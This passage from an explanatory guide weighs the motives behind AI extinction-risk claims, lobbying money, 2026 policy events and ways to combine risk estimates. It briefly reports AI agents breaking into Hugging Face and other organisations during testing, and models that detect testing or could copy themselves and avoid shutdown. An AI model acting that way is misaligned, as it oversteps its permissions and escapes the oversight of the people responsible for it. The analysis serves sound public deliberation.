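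The sponsored studies were as careful as the others, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias may come from choices that quality checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less closely, so a reader learns more from the results than from the conclusions.

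The size of sponsorship's effect on drug trial findings doesn't carry over to AI. A drug trial ends with a count of patients who got better, which limits how far a sponsor can push the findings. Estimates of extinction risk have no similar limit, so interests may well influence them more.

### Who gains from which conclusion

The table asks the same questions about each group. It lists possible gains, which don't show that anyone acted on them.

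| Group | Could gain if people think the danger is high | Could gain if people think it is low | What would go against their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Prestige, investment, rules that burden rivals | Freedom from rules, faster sales | Accepting limits that cost their own company most |
| Employees | Larger safety teams, a clear conscience about speaking up | Valuable shares, peace with colleagues | Giving up shares or a job |
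| Governments | More power over companies, grounds for export controls | Growth, a lead over rival countries | Holding back their own leading companies |
| Campaign groups and safety researchers | Donations, grants, attention | Very little | Announcing that the danger has fallen |
| Academic critics of extinction warnings | Very little | Standing, research funds for present harms | Conceding that extinction deserves some of those funds |
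| Investors in AI start-ups | A market for safety products | Fewer rules for the companies they own | Supporting rules that their own companies must follow |

Company leaders have strong motives both to exaggerate and to downplay the risk, so saying that they have a motive explains very little. It is more useful to ask which motive fits what a particular leader did. Campaign groups' interests are more one-sided. A group that exists to stop superintelligence would struggle to raise money after announcing that superintelligence is safe, and a critic known for calling extinction risk a distraction would be embarrassed to change sides.

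A person's interests can also change. While Yann LeCun worked at Meta, his reassurances about AI risk suited his employer. His new company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models, so he now also gains if people think language models are a dead end. He held both opinions long before he founded the company, so the company is probably not why he holds them.

### Where the money comes from

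The best-known funder of AI safety research is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. McAleese (2023), in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, estimated that Open Philanthropy had by then granted about $336 million for AI safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

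Some of the donors who have funded warnings about advanced AI have also invested in a company that develops it. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz joined it. A reader therefore can't sort their money neatly into "safety" and "industry".

Academic critics work with much smaller sums. The Distributed AI Research Institute started with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. But small grants can matter a great deal to a small institute. Both sides also sell books. *The AI Con*, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were both published in 2025.

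Much of the money in American politics goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November. Committees close to the technology industry spent $27.9 million of this, and committees that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. The side that wanted stricter rules thus spent about 60% more, contrary to the common view that the industry outspends its critics.

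Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much higher figure, over $180 million. It counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave, including to groups that don't disclose their donors, whereas Gage counts what the committees spent. Some of the companies' money supports regulation. Anthropic announced in February that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

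The largest industry network is Leading the Future, which opposes state AI rules. Gage lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes such committees as backed by OpenAI, but the $25 million Gage lists came from the Brockmans, not the company.

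Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and who lost. In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First runs the rival network, so it had an interest in reading the result that way.

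### July to November 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, and gave no probability of disaster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, which means many of the employees weren't defying their bosses.

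According to Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He also complained that Anthropic races because it thinks it is the only responsible developer (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers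 say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

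On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI was speeding up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then a global effort that would include authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support.

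David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also rejected an approval process and said product liability should discipline the companies instead. Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

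Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He said this in a video for Palisade Research, a safety non-profit collecting testimony from AI researchers. The Jerusalem Post reported his remarks in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

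*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October some people in Washington regarded the AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law, including risk assessments, independent audits and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Altman and Brockman published a memo in favour of shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but businesses with many small custom models can't, as *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports.

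### Does the capture charge fit?

Sacks's argument about costs holds whether or not Amodei is sincere. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that takes in $40 million. The burden therefore depends on which companies the law covers. In October, Sacks criticised a bill that would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and which he said Anthropic had written. He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

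His objection to the threshold also has some force. If a training run of that size costs $30 million and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the same run will cost about $5 million in five years. A fixed threshold would then catch companies that are nowhere near the frontier. Lawmakers can solve this by raising the threshold over time, or by adding a minimum revenue, as New York did. (Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.)

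Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. He denied any wrongdoing. Rules that spare start-ups would help the kind of company he invests in, just as rules that match Anthropic's existing practices would help Anthropic.

Karpf (2026), a critic with less at stake in these companies, thinks that Amodei believes what he says, but objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators based at Anthropic would stay independent. If they earn far less than the engineers beside them, they may soon apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, someone with a stake in the company will probably be paying them.

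The support of Altman and Musk counts against the idea that Amodei designed the September plan mainly to beat rivals. Neither would have much reason to endorse a plan that put OpenAI or xAI behind Anthropic. Their support fits Sacks's version better, in which the plan helps all the large companies and hurts small ones. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training and releases. The Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so he knew that this power could hurt his own company.

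Sacks's challenge to slow down voluntarily is a reasonable test of sincerity, but a refusal would prove little, because a leader who is bluffing would refuse, and one who fears disaster might also refuse because a less careful rival would take over. A partial slowdown is more informative. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. If that model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, the delay would cost about $1.2 billion. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic also already waits 14 days under its own version of the proposed speed limit.

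That is still much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had technical reasons for the six-week delay. Geoffrey Irving, who favours a pause, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot". Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in September, although OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful one.

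Brockman's case is the hardest to interpret. He co-wrote a memo in favour of limits after he and his wife gave $25 million to a network that fights state AI laws. He may have changed his mind, or he may want strict federal rules and no state rules. His next donations should be better evidence of which explanation is right than another memo would be.

### Does the "Cold War" reading fit?

Amodei gave Beijing some reason for its complaint. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and his plan combines talks with China and continued export controls against it. A slowdown on those terms would protect the American lead, which suits both American companies and the US government.

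But this reading doesn't explain why Trump's administration resisted the slowdown. If the warnings were a tactic to keep China behind, Trump should have welcomed them, yet he argued that slowing down would let China catch up. The Chinese government also has an interest in dismissing any argument that supports export controls. It seems to object more to the American terms than to the idea that AI is dangerous, since Veiga reports that Xi Jinping had warned in July of the need to keep AI from evading human control.

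### What a warning is worth

A statement against interest is one that would normally leave the speaker worse off. A costly signal is an action that requires too great a sacrifice for most people who don't mean it. The strength of either as evidence of sincerity depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if they believed in the danger, divided by the probability that they would give it if they didn't. But a sincere speaker can be wrong, so a warning raises the reader's belief in the danger by less than it raises their belief that the speaker is sincere.

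Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that people will lose control of AI unless companies slow down. Suppose also that a typical insider has a 60% chance of believing the claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Before any insider speaks, the chance that a given insider believes it is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 33%.

| What the insider does | Chance if they believe the claim | Chance if they don't | Ratio | Reader's probability that they believe it | Reader's probability that it is true |
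|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing so far | | | | 33% | 10% |
| Gives a warning that also helps their company | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Resigns with a warning and gives up shares | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 83% | 16% |
| Proves beyond doubt that they believe it | | | | 100% | 18% |

The resignation is much stronger evidence than the convenient warning, even though few insiders would resign in either case, because what matters is how many times more likely a resignation is in one case than in the other. Even perfect proof of sincerity would raise the reader's estimate of the danger only to 18%. A higher estimate would require evidence that insiders are good at telling real dangers from imagined ones.

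Coxon's resignation resembles the third row. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, so his warning didn't obviously serve that investment. He may gain fame or a career as a campaigner, though few people could count on either when they resign. His sincerity is hard to doubt, but one resignation doesn't show what his colleagues think.

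How convincing a costly signal is depends on how much the speaker expected to lose when they made the decision. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but his refusal is just as convincing. The agreement also gave other former employees a financial reason to stay silent, so their silence was weak evidence that they weren't worried.

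Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence deserves more weight than his "over 10%" estimate of the danger. The admission was clearly against his interest, because it could embarrass both his employer and the team he leads, and it concerns something he knows at first hand. A high estimate of the danger makes his team's work seem more important, so it is less clear that he had anything to lose by giving one.

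Nanda probably took less of a risk with his warning, because by late September the head of his company had supported Amodei's essay and warnings from employees had become common. As more people speak out, each new warning becomes safer to give and is therefore weaker evidence of how strongly the speaker believes it. Palisade also chose whose videos to collect, so the videos aren't evidence of how many researchers agree. Christiano is harder to judge because his seat on OpenAI's board gives him influence over the company he is worried about, but also a reason to present its problems as ones that good oversight can fix.

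### What a motive can't show

A motive can explain why someone makes an argument, but it can't show that the argument is false. Sacks may be protecting his investments and still be right about fixed costs. Samrat X and Sharma likewise write that AI leaders' self-serving motives and a real danger are "not mutually exclusive". Readers should first check what they can of an argument directly, and consider motives mainly when judging the parts they can't check.

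Ignoring everyone with a stake would leave almost no informed people, because those without one have often had no reason to learn the subject. Most people who know how frontier models are trained work for the companies that train them, used to, or hope to. Most people who have studied extinction for years depend on donors who worry about it, and many critics have built careers on opposing these researchers.

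Readers may also examine only the motives of the side they disagree with. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because Anthropic wants investors should apply a similar discount to reassurances from Andreessen, who invests in AI companies. Applying both discounts may leave the reader's view almost unchanged, which is better than shifting it towards one side only because they didn't look up that side's conflicts of interest.

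Agreement between people with opposing interests deserves extra weight because the same motive can't explain both opinions. For example, Sacks and Amodei disagree about most of the November plan, but both accept that some rules could make sense for true frontier companies. That shared view is a safer starting point for a law than anything only one of them supports.

### A disclosure checklist

1. Who pays the speaker now, and who has paid them in the past five years?
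2. Which shares or options do they hold, including in former employers, and when do those vest?
3. Who are their organisation's largest donors, and what else do those donors fund or own?
4. What is the speaker asking for, and who would bear the cost? Compare the proposed rule with what their own organisation already does.
5. Did they hold this opinion before they had a stake in it?
6. What did speaking out cost them, and can an outsider verify that? Count what they expected to lose at the time, even if they later kept it.
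7. Has the speaker signed anything that limits what they can say?
8. Who chose to publish the statement, and what did they leave out?
9. What would the same person have to say for it to go against their interest, and have they ever said it?

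## Combining the estimates and deciding what to do

A reader who has checked each source's expertise, track record and motives may still have estimates that differ a hundredfold. Governments have to decide what to fund and what to forbid despite this disagreement. Some critics think those decisions shouldn't use the estimates at all, because they consider them guesses even when averaged.

### The case against using the numbers

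Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters know only three ways to convince a sceptic. They can count similar past cases (a reference class), as car insurers do; calculate from a theory that people already trust; or offer their own judgement and point to their record.

There is no good reference class or tested theory for extinction caused by AI. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution each resemble it in some way, but neither shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Asteroids are the exception among unprecedented disasters because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use nuclear test data to estimate what size of impact would ruin the world's harvests.

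Track records don't help because ordinary scoring rules barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

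They also object that it is illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a number without a justification can't make such a belief less controversial. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, above all those that build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

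### Why a number is hard to avoid

The usual reply is that every decision relies on some probability, whether or not anyone states it. *Probabilities Without Measurements* gives the example of packing an umbrella, which depends on what people believe about tomorrow's rain and what they want. The reply is slightly overstated, because a decision implies only a limit on the probability. If a rule is worth its cost only when the risk is above 2.5%, a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk is no higher than that, but it needn't have a particular figure in mind.

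Narayanan and Kapoor imply such limits too. They say Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a probability judgement about the same future with no better reference class to support it. A commenter under their essay objected that uncertainty cuts both ways.

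In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander argues that percentages are clearer than words. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than for a 25% chance, yet "unlikely" covers both. He adds that giving a probability doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. For example, a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads.

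How much is known still matters to whoever has to act. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) therefore separates the probability of a judgement from the confidence behind it, as the IPCC does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it and say that AI forecasts do badly on two aspects of confidence, because the evidence is weak and reasonable people disagree widely. That is a good reason to report the range of estimates and the quality of the evidence alongside any figure, but not to withhold the figure.

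Friedman (2019) argues in *War and Chance* that foreign policy officials make worse high-stakes decisions by avoiding assessments of uncertainty. In survey experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. But when they made the estimates themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. A minister should probably read other people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe before making one.

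Another approach tries to do without probabilities. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing actions, criticising them, and repeating this until only one survives. This is a good way to find flaws in a policy. But if two policies survive and the budget covers only one, choosing between them seems to require some view of which danger is more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no law should depend on one person's 10% estimate. But even rough estimates can show which policies make sense across their whole range.

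### Three averages of the same estimates

Suppose five equally credible people put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 0.4%, 3%, 5%, 25% and 50%. These figures are invented, but real estimates cover at least as wide a range. Besides the median and the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, a third common way to combine them is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability p first becomes odds, o = p / (1 − p). The combined odds are then

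(o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5)

which convert back to a probability as o / (1 + o).

| Method | Result | If the lowest estimate were 0.004% | If the highest were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 16.7% | 16.6% | 24.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.9% | 2.8% | 10.3% |

Nobody can shift the median by exaggerating, but using it would also mean ignoring the person who estimated 50%, even if she had seen something the others hadn't.

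The arithmetic mean is right if one of the five has the correct model of the world and the reader can't tell which, because averaging is then the same as weighting scenarios by their probability. The highest estimates dominate the mean, so it hardly changes if the most sceptical person becomes a hundred times more sceptical, which is a serious fault if that person has good evidence.

The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 0.4% to 0.004% as a large change of opinion, which suits groups whose members each have different evidence. However, careless extreme answers can distort the result. If one person says exactly 0%, the combined estimate is 0%, whatever the others say.

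The geometric mean has done well on ordinary questions. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean beat the median and the arithmetic mean. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) show in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that, under certain assumptions, it gives the same answer as treating other people's opinions as evidence and updating on them by Bayes' rule. When people share starting beliefs, the arithmetic mean can do this only in trivial cases. But no test has covered extinction, where the methods differ much more than they do on questions with estimates between 10% and 90%.

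Expected losses depend on the mean of the estimates, which is 16.7% for the five above. If an insurer covered five cities for the same sum each, and their flood risks matched these estimates, it would have to charge an average of 16.7% of that sum to break even. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates span orders of magnitude, and the mean can mislead here as a description of opinion, since it is higher than three of the five estimates.

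### When opinion falls into two camps

Any average is least useful when opinion is split. Suppose half of a large group says 0.4% and the other half says 25%. The arithmetic mean is 12.7% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.5%, but nobody in the group believes either figure. The median is unstable, because one more person on either side would move it to 0.4% or 25%.

News also changes the two averages differently. Suppose something happens that everyone agrees is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The geometric mean rises to 9.9%, whether the reader updates before or after averaging. The arithmetic mean rises to 25.6% if the reader updates each camp's estimate before averaging, but to 30.4% if the reader averages first. The higher figure also accounts for how strongly each camp expected the event. The worried camp thought it more likely in advance, so a reader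 who is unsure which camp is right should now trust that camp more.

When there are two camps, reporting both estimates and the reader's weight on each is more informative than reporting a single average. Someone who is 50% sure the sceptics are right may make the same choice today as someone who thinks the risk is 12.7%, but the first person should expect new evidence to change their estimate a lot.

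### Weighting experts by test questions

The averages so far give everyone equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which weights experts by their performance. Researchers have used it on volcanic eruptions, nuclear accidents and melting ice sheets.

The organiser first asks experts about quantities in their field whose values the organiser knows or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high figures, chosen so that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value fall below the low figure and about one above the high figure. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If the remaining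 true values split evenly above and below the middle figures, an expert with two misses on each side scores about 0.62, and one with four on each side scores about 0.006.

The organiser multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The organiser then applies the weights to the questions nobody can answer yet.

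*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), by Abigail Colson and Cooke, reviewed 33 professional studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them on the same questions used to set the weights, and in 26 on questions held back for a fairer test. On the held-back questions, the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights. That is a drawback for catastrophic risk, where ranges that are too narrow may be the more dangerous mistake.

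Finding suitable test questions is harder. An organiser can test a volcanologist on past eruptions similar to the one being forecast. The organiser could ask AI experts about next year's time horizons or the number of serious AI incidents, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relationship with long-term risk estimates. If the same is true of other groups, the weights would be nearly unrelated to those estimates, and the weighted average would usually land near the unweighted one. The method would be more useful for parts of the problem, such as how quickly dangerous abilities spread to open models.

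### Should experts meet in the middle?

Philosophers have a related dispute about what epistemic peers should do when they disagree. Epistemic peers are people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly and work out the share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. He argues that each should become much less confident in their answer, because they have been right equally often in the past and neither has good reason to assume the other made the mistake.

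Adam Elga defends the equal-weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before two friends compare answers, each should estimate their own chance of being right if they turn out to disagree. If a friend puts that chance at 50%, the disagreement itself gives them no reason to raise it.

Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 5%. One person reads it correctly and says 5%, while a peer misreads it and says 45%. If both move to 25%, the first person has to give up a correct answer, and the two end up with equally respectable estimates even though only one of them reasoned well. Kelly thinks people should consider the original evidence as well as the peer's disagreement, so the better reasoner may be justified in moving less.

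The problem with Kelly's view is that someone who misread the evidence feels just as sure as someone who read it well. Christensen answers that people should judge each other's reliability without using the disputed reasoning. On AI risk, though, they have very little undisputed reasoning to use instead. Elga accepts that opponents in complicated moral and political arguments may not regard each other as peers, because they disagree about so many related questions. In the 2023 discussions, the worried group and the sceptics disagreed even about how far to trust long theoretical arguments, so each side had a reason to think the other less reliable.

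Even if the two groups had accepted the equal-weight view, they would still have had to choose how to average their estimates. Their initial medians were 25% and 0.1%, which average to about 12.6% using the arithmetic mean and 1.8% using the geometric mean of odds.

Unlike either camp, a layperson usually has no expert judgement of their own to defend. On the equal-weight view, they should decide how reliable the experts are before looking at the experts' conclusions, and then average the estimates. On Kelly's view, they should also weigh the arguments, but only as far as they can follow them. Both views suggest starting from an average when the dispute is too technical to judge. The layperson can then move away from that average if they find a definite mistake, such as a conditional estimate presented as an overall one. They can check their judgement by asking whether the mistake would have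 seemed as serious if correcting it had moved the estimate the other way.

### When a measure is worth its cost

The rule for inferring officials' beliefs from their actions also works for choosing an action. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without some measure, and s the share of that risk the measure removes, so that the measure reduces the chance of catastrophe by p × s. With a loss of L and a cost of C, it is worth taking when

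p × s × L > C, or p > C / (s × L)

The right-hand side is the threshold. A reader doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below this number.

This example assumes a global catastrophe that kills 800 million people and values each life at $1 million, well below the figure that regulators in rich countries use. The loss, L, is therefore $800 trillion. The costs and effects in the table are invented to show the method.

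| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | How many of the five estimates exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and incident reports | $10 billion | 1% | 0.125% | 5 |
| DNA-order screening and better defences for hospitals and power grids | $100 billion | 5% | 0.25% | 5 |
| Licences and compulsory delays for frontier models | $2 trillion | 10% | 2.5% | 4 |
| A ten-year worldwide pause | $40 trillion | 50% | 10% | 2 |

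With these figures, testing and better defences are worth their cost whether p(doom) is 0.4% or 25%. Even at 0.4%, the testing programme costs $10 billion and prevents an expected loss of $32 billion. People who disagree sharply about p(doom) can therefore support both measures.

The decision on a pause does depend on who is right. For this one measure, it also depends on which average the reader uses, because the arithmetic mean of 16.7% is above the pause's threshold, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are below it.

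The share of risk removed, s, can matter more than p. If many developers evaded the pause, so that it removed only 5% of the risk, the threshold would rise to 100% and no estimate of p could justify the pause. If the pause shifted development to less careful companies, s could be negative, and a higher p would then be a stronger reason against the pause. Two people who both put the risk at 30% may therefore want opposite policies because they expect the pause to have different effects on that risk.

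The formula also needs the risk without the measure, which estimates often don't give. If a forecaster puts the risk at 5% because she expects governments to introduce strict licensing, her figure is not an argument against licensing, since she might put the risk at 15% without it.

Growiec and Prettner use a formal economic model to reach a similar conclusion about spending. They ask what a planner acting for humanity would pay to reduce extinction risk, and find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in safety. If nobody could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. The gains from a good outcome could outweigh the remaining risk only if the value of ever greater wealth has no upper limit. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

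### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

A loss can be so large that its probability hardly matters to the decision. If a catastrophe would also prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, each valued at $1 million, the threshold for the testing programme would fall to one in 10 billion. The disagreement between 0.4% and 25% would then make no difference to the decision, and almost no evidence could change it.

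Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they give up in life. The same reasoning would justify spending everything on whichever disaster someone described as infinitely bad. It also fails if the benefits are infinite too, because the calculation then has no answer. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the benefits of powerful AI may be as "infinite" as the risks, since it could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

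One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but the result then depends on the period over which people measure the risk. A 0.4% risk by 2100 is about 0.005% a year if it is constant. Someone who ignores risks below 0.01% would therefore ignore it if they measured it per year, but not if they measured it over the whole period to 2100.

A safer check is to calculate first with only the people alive now, as the table does. If a measure passes, people can support it without taking a view on the value of future generations. If it passes only after someone adds quadrillions of future people, the case for it depends on a contested moral theory and on arithmetic that few governments would accept. Most of the AI debate doesn't involve tiny probabilities. Even 0.4% is one in 250, and governments pay to track asteroids that are far less likely to strike. However, the chance that a single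 measure prevents a catastrophe can be much smaller. For the testing programme it is 0.4% × 1%, or one in 25,000.

### Measures for people who still disagree

The two camps aren't likely to merge soon. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says a middle ground between its view and that of *AI 2027* is hard to find. But *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written jointly by people from both sides, reports substantial agreement on near-term policy.

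Much of that agreement concerns resilience. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists "no regret" policies that would help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. Its resilience strategy also includes policies that help only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, such as promoting open models, which could make a superintelligence harder to control.

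In May 2026 the same two authors argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting access to AI gains a few months at most, because open models catch up. They prefer defences at later steps of an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which also work against attackers who don't use AI. The argument is strong for misuse but weaker for loss of control, because DNA screening would take one weapon away from a system that nobody can shut down but wouldn't stop the system itself.

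**Gathering evidence** can be worth a lot. Suppose an official gives each camp a 50% chance of being right, and so puts the risk at 12.7%. The pause in the table then has an expected net benefit of 0.127 × 0.5 × $800 trillion − $40 trillion, or $10.8 trillion. If she could first find out which camp was right, she would pause only if it was the worried camp, in which case the net benefit would be $60 trillion. Her expected net benefit would then be $30 trillion, so the answer is worth $19.2 trillion to her. Research with a 1% chance of providing it would be worth $192 billion. This assumes that the answer comes in time, which the evidence dilemma puts in doubt.

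Winter and Bullock want governments to spend heavily now on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, but to avoid strict rules until the need is clear. They warn that building such institutions takes years, and argue that even a 5% chance that a measure helps would repay the money many times over. That argument is too permissive. It would justify almost any project labelled "AI safety", so each project still needs at least a rough estimate of s.

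**Commitments triggered by warning signs**, like the "if-then" commitments in companies' safety frameworks, let people agree on a policy while they still disagree about the risk. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.4% rejects the licences in the table, because their threshold is 2.5%. Suppose she sees a 5% chance that independent testers will find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and that this finding would raise her estimate to 4%. She can then support a law that introduces licences only if testers find such a model. A worried colleague would prefer licences now, but he expects testers to find one, so the law would bring in licences in many of the futures he fears.

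The trigger has to be precise. Leading companies have weakened their own promises to pause, so someone other than these companies should decide whether a model has met the trigger. A good trigger would also include incidents outside the laboratory, such as the Hugging Face breach, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

Reversible steps limit the harm from a wrong estimate. A company that delays a model by 60 days can still release it, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The two models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June 2026 were available again within three weeks. Rules are often harder to undo. Winter and Bullock note that regulation tends to persist, and American limits on encryption software ended only after court rulings and executive action. Giving a rule an expiry date helps, because its supporters then have to make their case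 again with newer evidence.
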